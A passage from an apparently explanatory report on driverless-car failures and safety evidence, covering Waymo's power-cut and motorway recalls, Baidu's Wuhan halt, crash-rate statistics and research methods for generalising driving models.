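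Such designs usually consider one car at a time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 400 stops in the road for half an hour once in every 1,000 hours of driving. An average of 0.2 cars will be stopped at any moment, and if the stops are independent, a small team can deal with them. But cars in a fleet run the same software, rely on the same remote staff and drive in the same city, so one event can stop many of them at once.

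### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went out across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped with their hazard lights on and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but may ask a person to confirm that a crossing is safe. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. The power cut also caused a sharp rise in requests for confirmation, which led to a backlog. Waymo says the slow replies contributed to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

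A small model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 12 people assist 500 cars, and each request takes one minute, so the team can handle 720 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car drives for an hour between requests, and the team receives about 490 requests an hour. If dark junctions reduce that interval to ten minutes, the cars would need more than 2,700 answers an hour to avoid waiting. The team can still give only 720, which keeps about 120 cars moving. The other 380 are stopped in the road, and each stop lasts an average of 32 minutes.

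These numbers are invented. Waymo did not publish how many requests there were, how long the delays lasted or how many cars blocked traffic. In the model, the jam occurs because all the requests go to the same small team, even though no car is defective and each request is reasonable on its own.

Stopped cars can also trap one another. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. If a worker tells the car at the back of a queue to proceed, it still can't move, because the car in front is waiting for a separate response.

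Waymo eventually paused the service as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. It directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

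This is a sensible fix for the base-rate problem. A single dark traffic light is rare and might be a perception error, so it is worth checking. Once the car has been told about a power cut, it should expect dark lights. The drawback is that crossings get less human review, and the 7,000 successful crossings are not enough to show how much that affects safety. Waymo did not say how many of them a person had confirmed. Even if 5,000 had gone ahead without help and without an accident, the 95 percent upper limit on the accident rate would be about 6 in 10,000 crossings.

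The update also covers only power cuts. An earthquake or a mobile network failure could produce a different surge of requests, and a network failure would also cut off the assistance.

### The halt of Baidu's cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. The traffic police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m. They gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and said that all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

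In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, one passenger, Mr Lu, said his car stopped in the middle of an elevated road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. He tried the emergency call repeatedly but couldn't get through. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the hard shoulder, and he stayed inside because he did not know where he could walk to. Police and a driver from the company reached him at about 11 p.m.

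The car eventually moved to the shoulder, so it could evidently still steer and cross a lane, or had regained the ability, and its sensors and motors had probably not failed permanently. Mr Lu would have been much less exposed if it had been able to make the same manoeuvre at the start. But the fault may have disabled some necessary function until engineers restored it, and his account is not enough to establish whether that happened.

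Customer service staff told passengers that the problem was the network. A commentary on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that losing contact with the company's cloud platform triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped the cars where they were, and that several vehicles behind ran into them. This is not an official finding, but it is plausible because it would explain why so many cars stopped together and why the emergency calls failed too. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had resumed a limited service in outlying districts in August but had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

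If the commentary is right, the cars reached the edge of their domain when they lost a connection that the system depended on. Weather, road type and unfamiliar images had little to do with it. The road had not changed, and an OOD detector checking the camera images would have flagged nothing. A specification can list the connection as a condition, since the ISO taxonomy includes radio connections, and an ODD monitor can easily detect its loss. It is harder to choose a response that is still safe when every car in the city makes it at once.

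It would also mean that the same failure stranded the passengers and prevented the company from reaching them through remote assistance, which is supposed to help a car that cannot continue. In San Francisco, the connection worked but replies were slow, so more staff would have shortened the queue. More staff in Wuhan could have done little without a link to the cars.

Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, relayed in 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). The sources also said that the industry ministry and two other bodies had told cities with such services to carry out safety checks. A mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems followed in the summer and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the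 standard contains explicit requirements for when a minimal risk strategy begins and how the car carries it out. A Baidu company was among the firms that helped draft the standard.

According to 凤凰网, the version that drafters submitted for approval in June requires the car to carry out a reasonable strategy with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The car may not leave the problem to remote staff. Under such a rule, a car that loses its connection on an elevated road would have to look for a better place to stop if its sensors and controls still work.

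An approval test with one car would probably not reveal the problem Wuhan had, because a single car that loses its connection and stops with its hazard lights on may cause only a brief delay. To measure how a hundred such stops affect a city's main roads, testers would have to cut the connection of a whole simulated fleet at rush hour, then count how many cars reach the roadside and time how long callers to the emergency lines wait for an answer.

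## What happened when driverless cars went onto motorways

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to motorways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Within a year, its cars had driven into closed lanes so often that California barred them from all the state's motorways, and the company stopped using motorways elsewhere too. Over the same period, Waymo reported that this fleet had crash rates far below those of human drivers.

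### From the launch to the first recall

Waymo prepared for motorways by carrying employees, journalists and other guests on them for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, the company's software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said his team had studied hazards including roadworks, police activity, animals, hydroplaning and motorcyclists riding between lanes. He said the team had made sure the system could handle them all. The cars would drive at about 65 mph (105 km/h) and might take ordinary streets in heavy rain.

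The first known entries into motorway roadworks happened in April 2026. Waymo described them in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

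On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed motorway lanes with active roadworks. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 19 May, Waymo took its cars off motorways again.

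In June, Waymo recalled the driving system in 3,871 vehicles, all those that could use motorways without a driver. A recall of this kind commits the company to fixing the software but leaves the cars on the road. The new version recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in them. It also responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its procedures too, to keep cars out of planned roadworks and to let remote staff do more if a car entered them.

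Waymo began to resume motorway driving on 25 June, according to its amended filing of 2 July, which is the best authority. The software update started on 16 June, and every driverless car had the new version by 29 June. Other accounts differ, partly because Waymo filed twice. Its filing of 17 June described the remedy as still to come, so Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that the company was working on a fix. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* later dated the return only to "the summer".

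### Closed lanes again in the autumn

Waymo extended its motorway service to Austin in September. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars had eight more incidents involving closed motorway lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were driving slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car briefly went onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

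Waymo changed its operations on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. These may be the same three cars reported near Burlingame, with one of the dates wrong, but Kelety (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, attributes the 5 November date to a DMV spokesperson. If both dates are right, three cars entered closed lanes on two separate occasions within a week.

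The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's motorways, on the ground that they pose an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department stressed that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. To have the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. Waymo told CBS News that it can continue testing on motorways with a specialist behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

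Waymo also paused motorway service in all its other markets. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, and at the end of the month it had no final remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents, but eleven is too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each entry into a closed lane carried a 24 percent chance of a collision, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in eleven independent entries.

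### Which part failed at the cones

Waymo said its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs. But the road authority had planned the roadworks in advance, so a car with an up-to-date list of closures would not have needed to read the signs. The company could therefore respond by giving its cars better information as well as better software.

The cause of the May entries is less clear. Waymo attributes them to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the roadworks. In the first case, a car might detect the closure but move into the closed lane anyway to avoid a merging lorry. In the second, it might treat the closed lane as an empty stretch of motorway, which would also fit Slade's account of a car that sped up.

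A car that passes between two cones without hitting either has probably detected them, but it may not have recognized that a row of cones forms a boundary. That would be a failure of comprehension like TransFuser++'s at the blocked road. Waymo's filing doesn't contain enough detail to confirm that this happened.

The attempt to pass the traffic break looks similar. Patrol cars are large and well lit, and the taxi steered around them. It probably treated them as slow traffic to overtake and failed to recognise that they were deliberately holding everyone back. Again, this is inferred from the car's behaviour, because no published account gives the cause.

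According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recalls, Waymo adjusted the permitted scope of operation on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, then added restrictions on 10 and 11 November after the three further entries. Excluding closed lanes is hard to enforce because road crews move cones during the night and police can close a lane in a minute, so the list of closures is always somewhat out of date. Where the list is wrong, the car has to recognise the closure for itself, and its ability to do that was in doubt.

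Waymo could reliably identify motorways from a map, but not which trips would meet a closed lane. It therefore excluded all motorway trips to avoid the small share that would meet one.

### Cars in floodwater

In the first flood case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). It detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in, and the flood swept it away. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, because of a defect, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

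The car's perception system produced a warning, so the failure was in how the car responded. Slowing down is a sensible response to most uncertain hazards, but it helps much less with deep water, where most of the harm comes from entering at all. If the car estimates a 10 percent chance that the water is impassable, stopping is the better choice when driving into deep water would do more than nine times as much harm as stopping for a harmless puddle. Losing a car, perhaps with a passenger inside, is easily that much worse, unless stopping creates a serious risk of being hit from behind.

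The same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude conditions in which they were more likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required the company to file an amended report.

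Later that month, another empty car stopped in deep water in Midtown Atlanta. Waymo said the storm developed so quickly that the street flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. If the company's controls relied on such warnings, the car was outside its intended conditions before they could respond. The new restrictions may also not have covered the street, since Waymo had aimed them at faster roads. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and then, with more storms forecast, in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

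Heavy rain reached San Francisco on 18 November. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one Waymo car temporarily blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. The disabled car may have driven into water it should have avoided. The car at the junction may have stopped for the water, as the San Antonio car failed to do, but in a place where it blocked traffic. The report does not give enough detail to confirm either explanation.

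Waymo suspended the Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. that day, after the streets had flooded. For the next storm, it took its cars off the road at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the rain. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. As with closed lanes, a coarse limit worked. A company can use a forecast to suspend service across a whole city much more reliably than a car can judge the depth of a puddle.

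### School buses and a hidden police officer

Two other recalls involve hazards that the cars recognised correctly. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then set off again too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature treated a waiting car as a possible obstruction and moved it on to clear the path.

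The feature caused this behaviour only after a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system more often classified the car as obstructing someone. The fault lay in how the system prioritised two rules, and a change in a different part of the system exposed it.

Waymo knew of twelve citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. It distributed a fix to all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened a query into whether that fix had failed, because most of the violations it had counted came after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

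The other case led to the second recall of 19 November 2026. In May, a Waymo car came to a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. It recognised the signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When they had passed, the car drove on without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the system had not retained the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view.

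A human driver would normally assume that the order still stood. The car's mistake was a failure of memory, so it is hard to classify as a problem of recognition, priority or the domain boundary. The taxi model of Manhattan failed in a similar way, since it had an accurate map but sometimes lost track of its position. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November and identified only one collision that the problem had caused.

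### Why "out-of-distribution" is an inference here

None of the filings describes what was in the training data, so they do not directly support calling all these scenes out-of-distribution. Anyone who uses the term for a Waymo incident is inferring what the data contained from the car's mistake, and a model can also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

Some of the evidence suggests that the failures involved conditions already familiar to the engineers or the system. Kreitmann's team had studied motorway roadworks before the launch, and after June the engineers could learn from the spring incidents. The school-bus failures came from conflicting rules about an object that the car had recognised. In San Antonio, the system flagged the water as a possible danger, so it had some representation of floods.

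Roadworks may still have been unfamiliar in a narrower sense. The data could have included thousands of closed lanes but very few in which the cones stood far apart, or in which another hazard forced the car towards them. To find out, we would need to know how many similar scenes were in the training data and how often the model made errors on them. Without these figures, the record shows only that the cars failed repeatedly in one recognisable kind of scene, including after a fix meant to address it.

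### Crash rates against human drivers

In June 2026, Waymo reported on its website that its rate of crashes causing serious injury or worse was 92 percent below that of human drivers. By the autumn, it was claiming 95 percent. These are the company's own figures, but they draw on crash reports that American law requires it to file, so outsiders can check much of the count.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) reached similar conclusions about an earlier period of driving. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, with a plausible range of 39 to 99 percent, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study, whose methods are open to inspection.

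The result depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. A taxi working in a crowded city centre meets more hazards per mile than the average car, so comparing it with a national average would be unfair. Kusano and colleagues used human crashes from the areas where Waymo operates and adjusted for where its cars had driven within those areas.

An invented city shows how much this matters. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 1 in the suburbs, and drive 30 percent of their miles in the centre. Their overall rate is

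0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9

Now suppose that the taxis drive 80 percent of their miles in the centre. Human drivers with the same mix would have a rate of

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4

If the taxis have 1 injury crash per million miles, their crash rate is 47 percent below the first benchmark and 71 percent below the second. The second comparison is fairer, and its adjustment makes these taxis look safer. The same adjustment would make a fleet that kept to quiet suburbs look less safe.

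The published study compared driving on ordinary streets only, and its data end in January 2025, before Waymo offered motorway rides to the public. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars drive well on city streets, but it doesn't directly show how they drive on motorways. The later figures of 92 and 95 percent are not motorway rates either. Philip Koopman, who studies the technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baron at the launch that miles at low speeds "don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds".

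Adding motorway trips also makes crash trends harder to interpret. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions the newspaper's own analysis, in which Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If a fleet has 1 crash per million miles on streets and 0.3 on motorways, moving a fifth of its driving from streets to motorways lowers its overall rate by 14 percent, to 0.86, even if its driving doesn't improve. Whether this contributed to the trend depends on how many motorway miles the analysis covered.

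Crash rates also leave out most of what worried the DMV. A car that speeds through roadworks without crashing adds only miles to the record, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. Crashes at motorway speed are also likely to be worse, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 65 mph it carries nearly seven times as much as at 25 mph.

### How many miles a claim about deaths requires

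Serious injuries are rare, and deaths are much rarer. At the launch, Waymo said its cars were five times safer than human-driven vehicles, which kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Koopman replied that Waymo could credibly claim to be on track to be safer than human drivers, but had not driven enough miles to show that its cars were less likely to cause deaths.

A simple calculation known as the rule of three shows how many miles would be enough. If a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile and the rate stays constant, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles is

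P(0) = e^(−rn)

This probability falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below

r < 3/n

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 40,000 deaths amount to about 1.2 per 100 million miles. The table shows what an operator could claim if its fleet had driven a given distance without any deaths.

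| Miles without a death | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with 1.2 for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.0 | Could be two and a half times as high |
| 200 million | 1.5 | Could be a quarter higher |
| 250 million | 1.2 | No higher |
| 1.25 billion | 0.24 | At least five times lower |

Waymo had driven about 100 million miles without a driver when it launched the motorway service. *Robotaxi vietati autostrada California* (2026), an article on the Italian news site Webnews, puts the total at 200 million by June 2026, though it is a weaker source than the company's own reports. Even with no deaths, 200 million miles would be somewhat too few to show that the fleet had a lower death rate per mile than the average American driver.

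The rule applies only to a record with no deaths. One death raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would need about 395 million miles to support the claim in the third row. Waymo's cars have been present at fatal crashes that other drivers caused, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Leaving such crashes out of the fleet's record is reasonable only if the human benchmark leaves them out too.

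It may also take a long time to show that a safe fleet is safe. A fleet whose true death rate is half that of human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 250 million miles, with only a 22 percent chance of having none. Most fleets that safe would need to drive much further before the difference was statistically clear.

Koopman pointed out that Waymo changes its software often, so miles driven on older versions may not reflect how the present system performs. On the totals above, the fleet drove about 14 million miles a month, so a single version would have to stay in service for about a year and a half to reach 250 million miles. Engineers can reasonably count some earlier miles, since most updates change only part of the system, but the school-bus failures show that a partial change can matter.

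Any claim about how often driverless cars have fatal crashes on motorways must be based on miles driven there, where human drivers also have fewer deaths per mile. If the human rate on motorways is 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 500 million motorway miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. At 14 million miles a month, with a tenth of them on motorways, that would take about 30 years. The fleet will probably grow much faster than that, but no company can drive enough motorway miles within a year of launching. Until then, evidence of safety on motorways has to come from less severe crashes, near misses and tests of particular hazards such as closed lanes.

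### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

Like Waymo's system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving has performed badly in some conditions. In October 2024, the American regulator opened an inquiry into it after four crashes in visibility reduced by sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars and began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. The next stage, an engineering analysis, can lead to a recall. According to the Los Angeles Times, the regulator has also opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, one day after its launch in Austin.

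Investigators set out to examine whether Full Self-Driving could detect reduced visibility and respond to it, and whether Tesla's updates had changed its performance in such conditions. A central question in the case is therefore whether the system can recognise the limits of its operating domain. Glare and fog remove information from a camera image, and Tesla's system has no lidar to compensate. To respond safely, the system must recognise when its cameras can no longer detect objects far enough ahead, and then slow down or alert the driver.

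Despite its name, the system in the inquiry is a Level 2 feature that a driver must supervise, so Tesla's crashes are hard to compare with Waymo's incidents. A crash in fog means that neither the system nor the driver prevented it, while cases where the driver took over in time mostly go unrecorded. A low number of crashes could reflect attentive drivers as much as a capable system. As with human crashes in fog, calculating a failure rate also requires an estimate of how much driving went well.

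### Competence on average and failure in one kind of scene

Waymo's low crash rates are hard to explain unless its cars can handle new situations. Over tens of millions of miles in several cities, they must have met many arrangements of pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans that no recording matched exactly. A system that could only repeat what it had learned in identical scenes would have crashed far more often than people do. The crash record is therefore better evidence of some general driving skill than most of the simulator results, at least for city streets.

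The closed-lane incidents are good evidence of that skill's limits. Waymo's engineers knew about the hazard before the launch and had thirteen incidents to study in the spring. They released a fix, but within months the cars were entering closed lanes again. If the driving system had learned that a row of cones closes a lane to approaching traffic, changes in the layout should have mattered little. The pattern is closer to that of the Go programs, where new variants of the same idea still worked after defenders had dealt with the known attacks.

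The remedy may have prevented most failures before the autumn incidents. The service had expanded, and a large fleet could still produce eleven in six weeks. Judging this would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars met. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November, so the cars entered a closed lane about once in every 260,000 trips. The rate per motorway trip would be higher, because most trips never use a motorway.

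If one trip in ten used a motorway, and one in a hundred of those came to a closed lane, the cars would have met about 2,900 closures and failed at one in 260. If only one motorway trip in a thousand came to a closed lane, they would have failed at one in 26. A failure rate of one in 260 would suggest a system that can handle closures but occasionally makes mistakes, while one in 26 would be alarming at 65 mph with workers on the road. Both rates are consistent with everything Waymo has reported, and with a very low overall crash rate.

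## Methods for widening the domain

To return to California's motorways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle closed lanes, because keeping them away from known roadworks is no longer enough. Engineers can add such an ability in several ways. In the best results so far, some of what a model learned carried over to scenes missing from its training.

### More data, and more of the rare scenes

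The simplest method is to record more driving. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations. The largest set came to about 30,000 hours. Some of the researchers work for the Chinese car maker Li Auto, which has an interest in the result. The models planned six seconds ahead from camera and lidar data, and the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path shrank with the amount of data:

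error ∝ (number of demonstrations)^(−0.188)

Doubling the data therefore cuts the error by about 12 percent, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data.

Zheng and colleagues improved a model's handling of rare scenes with only hundreds or thousands of extra recordings, while doubling the whole dataset would have taken 2 million. They kept the total amount of data fixed and added examples of two kinds of scene that the model handled badly, one of which was joining a highway from a side road. Doubling these examples reduced the error in such scenes by 9.7 to 16.9 percent, and quadrupling them reduced it by 22.8 to 32.9 percent.

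The gains were less regular when the model drove in simulation. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly once the dataset reached a few hundred thousand demonstrations. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* found a steadier decline in simulated failures as training compute grew. It counted a drive as a failure if the car collided or made much more or less progress than the human driver had, so the decline may partly reflect closer imitation. The fitted curve also levelled off above zero, which the researchers suspect is due to limited data and simplified inputs.

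*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which used up to 8,192 hours of driving data, found that once the dataset was large, larger models improved faster with extra data than smaller ones did. This could be because larger models partly learn a general skill, or because they can store more familiar cases.

The best argument that more data can lead to general skill is that models may learn to combine familiar elements. Zheng and colleagues report that, with enough data, their models began to do this when planning in new scenes. In the motorway example, 47 permitted values across 24 attributes produce about 6.3 million permitted combinations. A model that could learn each value separately and combine them would need examples of 47 values instead of millions of combinations. It could still fail where conditions interact, as when low sun reflects off a wet road.

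### Generated scenes

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator for scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record in quantity. Waymo built it by further training Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, to produce matching camera and lidar data. Genie 3 had already been trained on a large and varied set of videos. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, moving the other road users or making the car drive differently. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would record.

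Editing recorded scenes could help when a driving model has learned to rely on a misleading cue. If a model slows down at cones only because the surrounding traffic does, an engineer could remove the traffic from a recording and train the model on the altered scene, so that it learns to respond to the cones.

Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, an elephant and a lorry blocking the road, but the company gives no figure for how much the simulator improved its driving system. One example from February 2026 is a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo hasn't said whether it had trained the driving system on simulated floods, so the accident doesn't show that the method failed. Besides generating a hazard, engineers have to specify the right response and check that the car learns it.

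Generated data can also differ from what a real sensor would record. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, which contains no lidar measurements, and Waymo later trained it to produce them. A generated lidar image of an elephant may be accurate enough for training because an elephant is a large solid object. Spray and falling snow are harder to simulate because they scatter the laser light. A model trained on unrealistic returns could learn to rely on points that real lidar would not record.

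### Models pretrained on images and language

A driving model can also start from a foundation model that contains some knowledge of the world. Features from such models made the VISTA drivers far more robust to darkness and new scenery. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by Nvidia, adds a step in which the model writes a reason before it plans a path.

The model receives images from two forward cameras and the car's recent motion. Nvidia first trained it to produce driving paths, then trained it on 700,000 video clips with text that linked a visible cause to a decision, such as stopping because another car had reached the junction first. Finally, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward the model for sound reasons, for paths that agreed with them and for safe driving.

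On difficult scenes, the best of six proposed paths averaged 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. The improvement was about 12 percent, compared with 5 percent on ordinary scenes. Nvidia collected 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries and tested only in regions it had kept out of training. The results therefore measure driving in new places, although the training data may have included similar kinds of scenes.

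The evidence from simulated driving is weaker. In 75 difficult scenes, the rate at which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 percent, a difference of four or five scenes. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, well within the margin of error. When Nvidia counted only the encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same for both models (0.87 and 0.86 km).

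When Nvidia rewarded a driving model only for its reasoning, the reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the model's paths became slightly worse and agreed with its text less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the text and the path corrected this. In one scene with roadworks, the model had described an ordinary road before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it mentioned the cones and moved to the right.

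Nvidia also found a limit to the benefit of more data. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 clips reduced a small model's error by 13 percent, but expanding it to 2 million reduced the error by less than 1 percent more. Nvidia had fixed the number of training steps, so a longer run might have made better use of the extra clips. In a separate comparison, a model 14 times as large had 11 percent lower error.

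These results come from companies. Ullrich and colleagues reviewed the field for a peer-reviewed journal and regard foundation models as a promising way to improve generalisation. They also judged in January 2026 that human drivers were still better at taking everything relevant into account, such as whether it is a school day.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Recordings of careful drivers contain few near-collisions. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tried to add some to the training data for SimLingo, one of the models that did badly on CARLA's blocked roads. They used a simulator to run a form of DAgger, which trains a model on situations its own actions led to.

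While SimLingo drives, a rule-based expert program that knows the true positions of other road users runs alongside it. In one set of drives, the expert takes over after SimLingo hits something or breaks a traffic rule. Zhong and colleagues keep the data from the two seconds before the takeover, including the expert's recommendation for each moment, and from the recovery afterwards.

In the other set, the expert program tries to take over just before a crash becomes unavoidable. It simulates the next moments to check whether full braking would prevent the crash, and if so, SimLingo stays in control. Otherwise, the expert tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 centimetres, up to 3 metres, and at junctions it also tries driving on at reduced speed. It takes over when one of these plans works and the collision is about a second away.

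The sideways paths matter because an earlier expert program mostly braked. In about 30 percent of the moments recorded before a collision, the simulation predicted that the earlier program's advice would not have prevented a crash. Zhong and colleagues also restricted their expert to hazards within SimLingo's camera view, since a model can't learn to respond to a vehicle it cannot detect. The restricted expert succeeded on 82 percent of the routes in a standard CARLA benchmark, compared with 92 percent for the earlier program. Yet SimLingo succeeded on 73.5 percent after learning from the restricted expert, compared with 66.7 percent after conventional DAgger with the earlier program. The two training methods also used different takeover rules, so the choice of expert may not explain the whole gap.

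Zhong and colleagues collected about 51,000 training examples in 15 hours and retrained the model in three to four hours. Its driving score doubled from 22 to 44 on routes about ten times as long as the standard ones, where small errors have more time to compound. They then tested it on the paired routes of Fail2Drive, where its success rate rose from 55 to 66 percent on the changed routes and stayed at about 80 percent on the unchanged ones. The table shows the combined score on the changed routes.

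| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour needed | 31.2 | 62.0 |
| New appearance, braking needed | 71.1 | 81.2 |
| New appearance, steering needed | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| No response needed | 86.8 | 80.7 |

The improved model succeeded on 80 percent of the routes where a vehicle blocked the whole road, although its training had not included that scenario. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it had learned from other near-collisions to slow down or stop when something obstructs its path.

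The model succeeded on every changed route with a harmless obstacle or with roadworks on the opposite side, so it had not learned to stop for anything unusual. This is good evidence that it learned a partly general skill. Greater caution could still explain some of its extra stops at blocked roads, since it scored lower where no response was needed, and Zhong and colleagues think it became too cautious near oddly arranged construction sites.

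The model succeeded only 20 percent of the time when a wall blocked the road. In one run, it seemed to recognise the wall only at close range and braked too late. The figures for single scenarios are imprecise because Fail2Drive has only about six pairs of routes in each class. Part of the improvement may also come from the newer pretrained model that Zhong and colleagues substituted for SimLingo's, although the two versions performed about equally well on the standard benchmark.

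### New cities without local demonstrations

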